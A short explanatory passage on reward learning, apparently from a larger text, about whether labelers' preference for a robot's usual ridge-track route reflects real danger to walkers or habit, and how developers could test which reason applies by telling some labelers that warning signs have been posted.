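A preference for the robot's usual route can also be reasonable. Walkers on the ridge track may not expect a robot and may not get out of its way. If developers corrected the labels to remove the effect of the robot's routine, they would lose a warning about a real danger. But if they left the labels unchanged, the robot might keep avoiding the track long after walkers had got used to the robot.

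Developers could find out which reason applies by telling some labelers that signs now warn walkers about the robot. If those labelers no longer mind the unusual route, they were concerned about the walkers, and developers can include that danger in the reward directly. If they still mind it, developers can ask whether they want robots to keep to a routine for its own sake.
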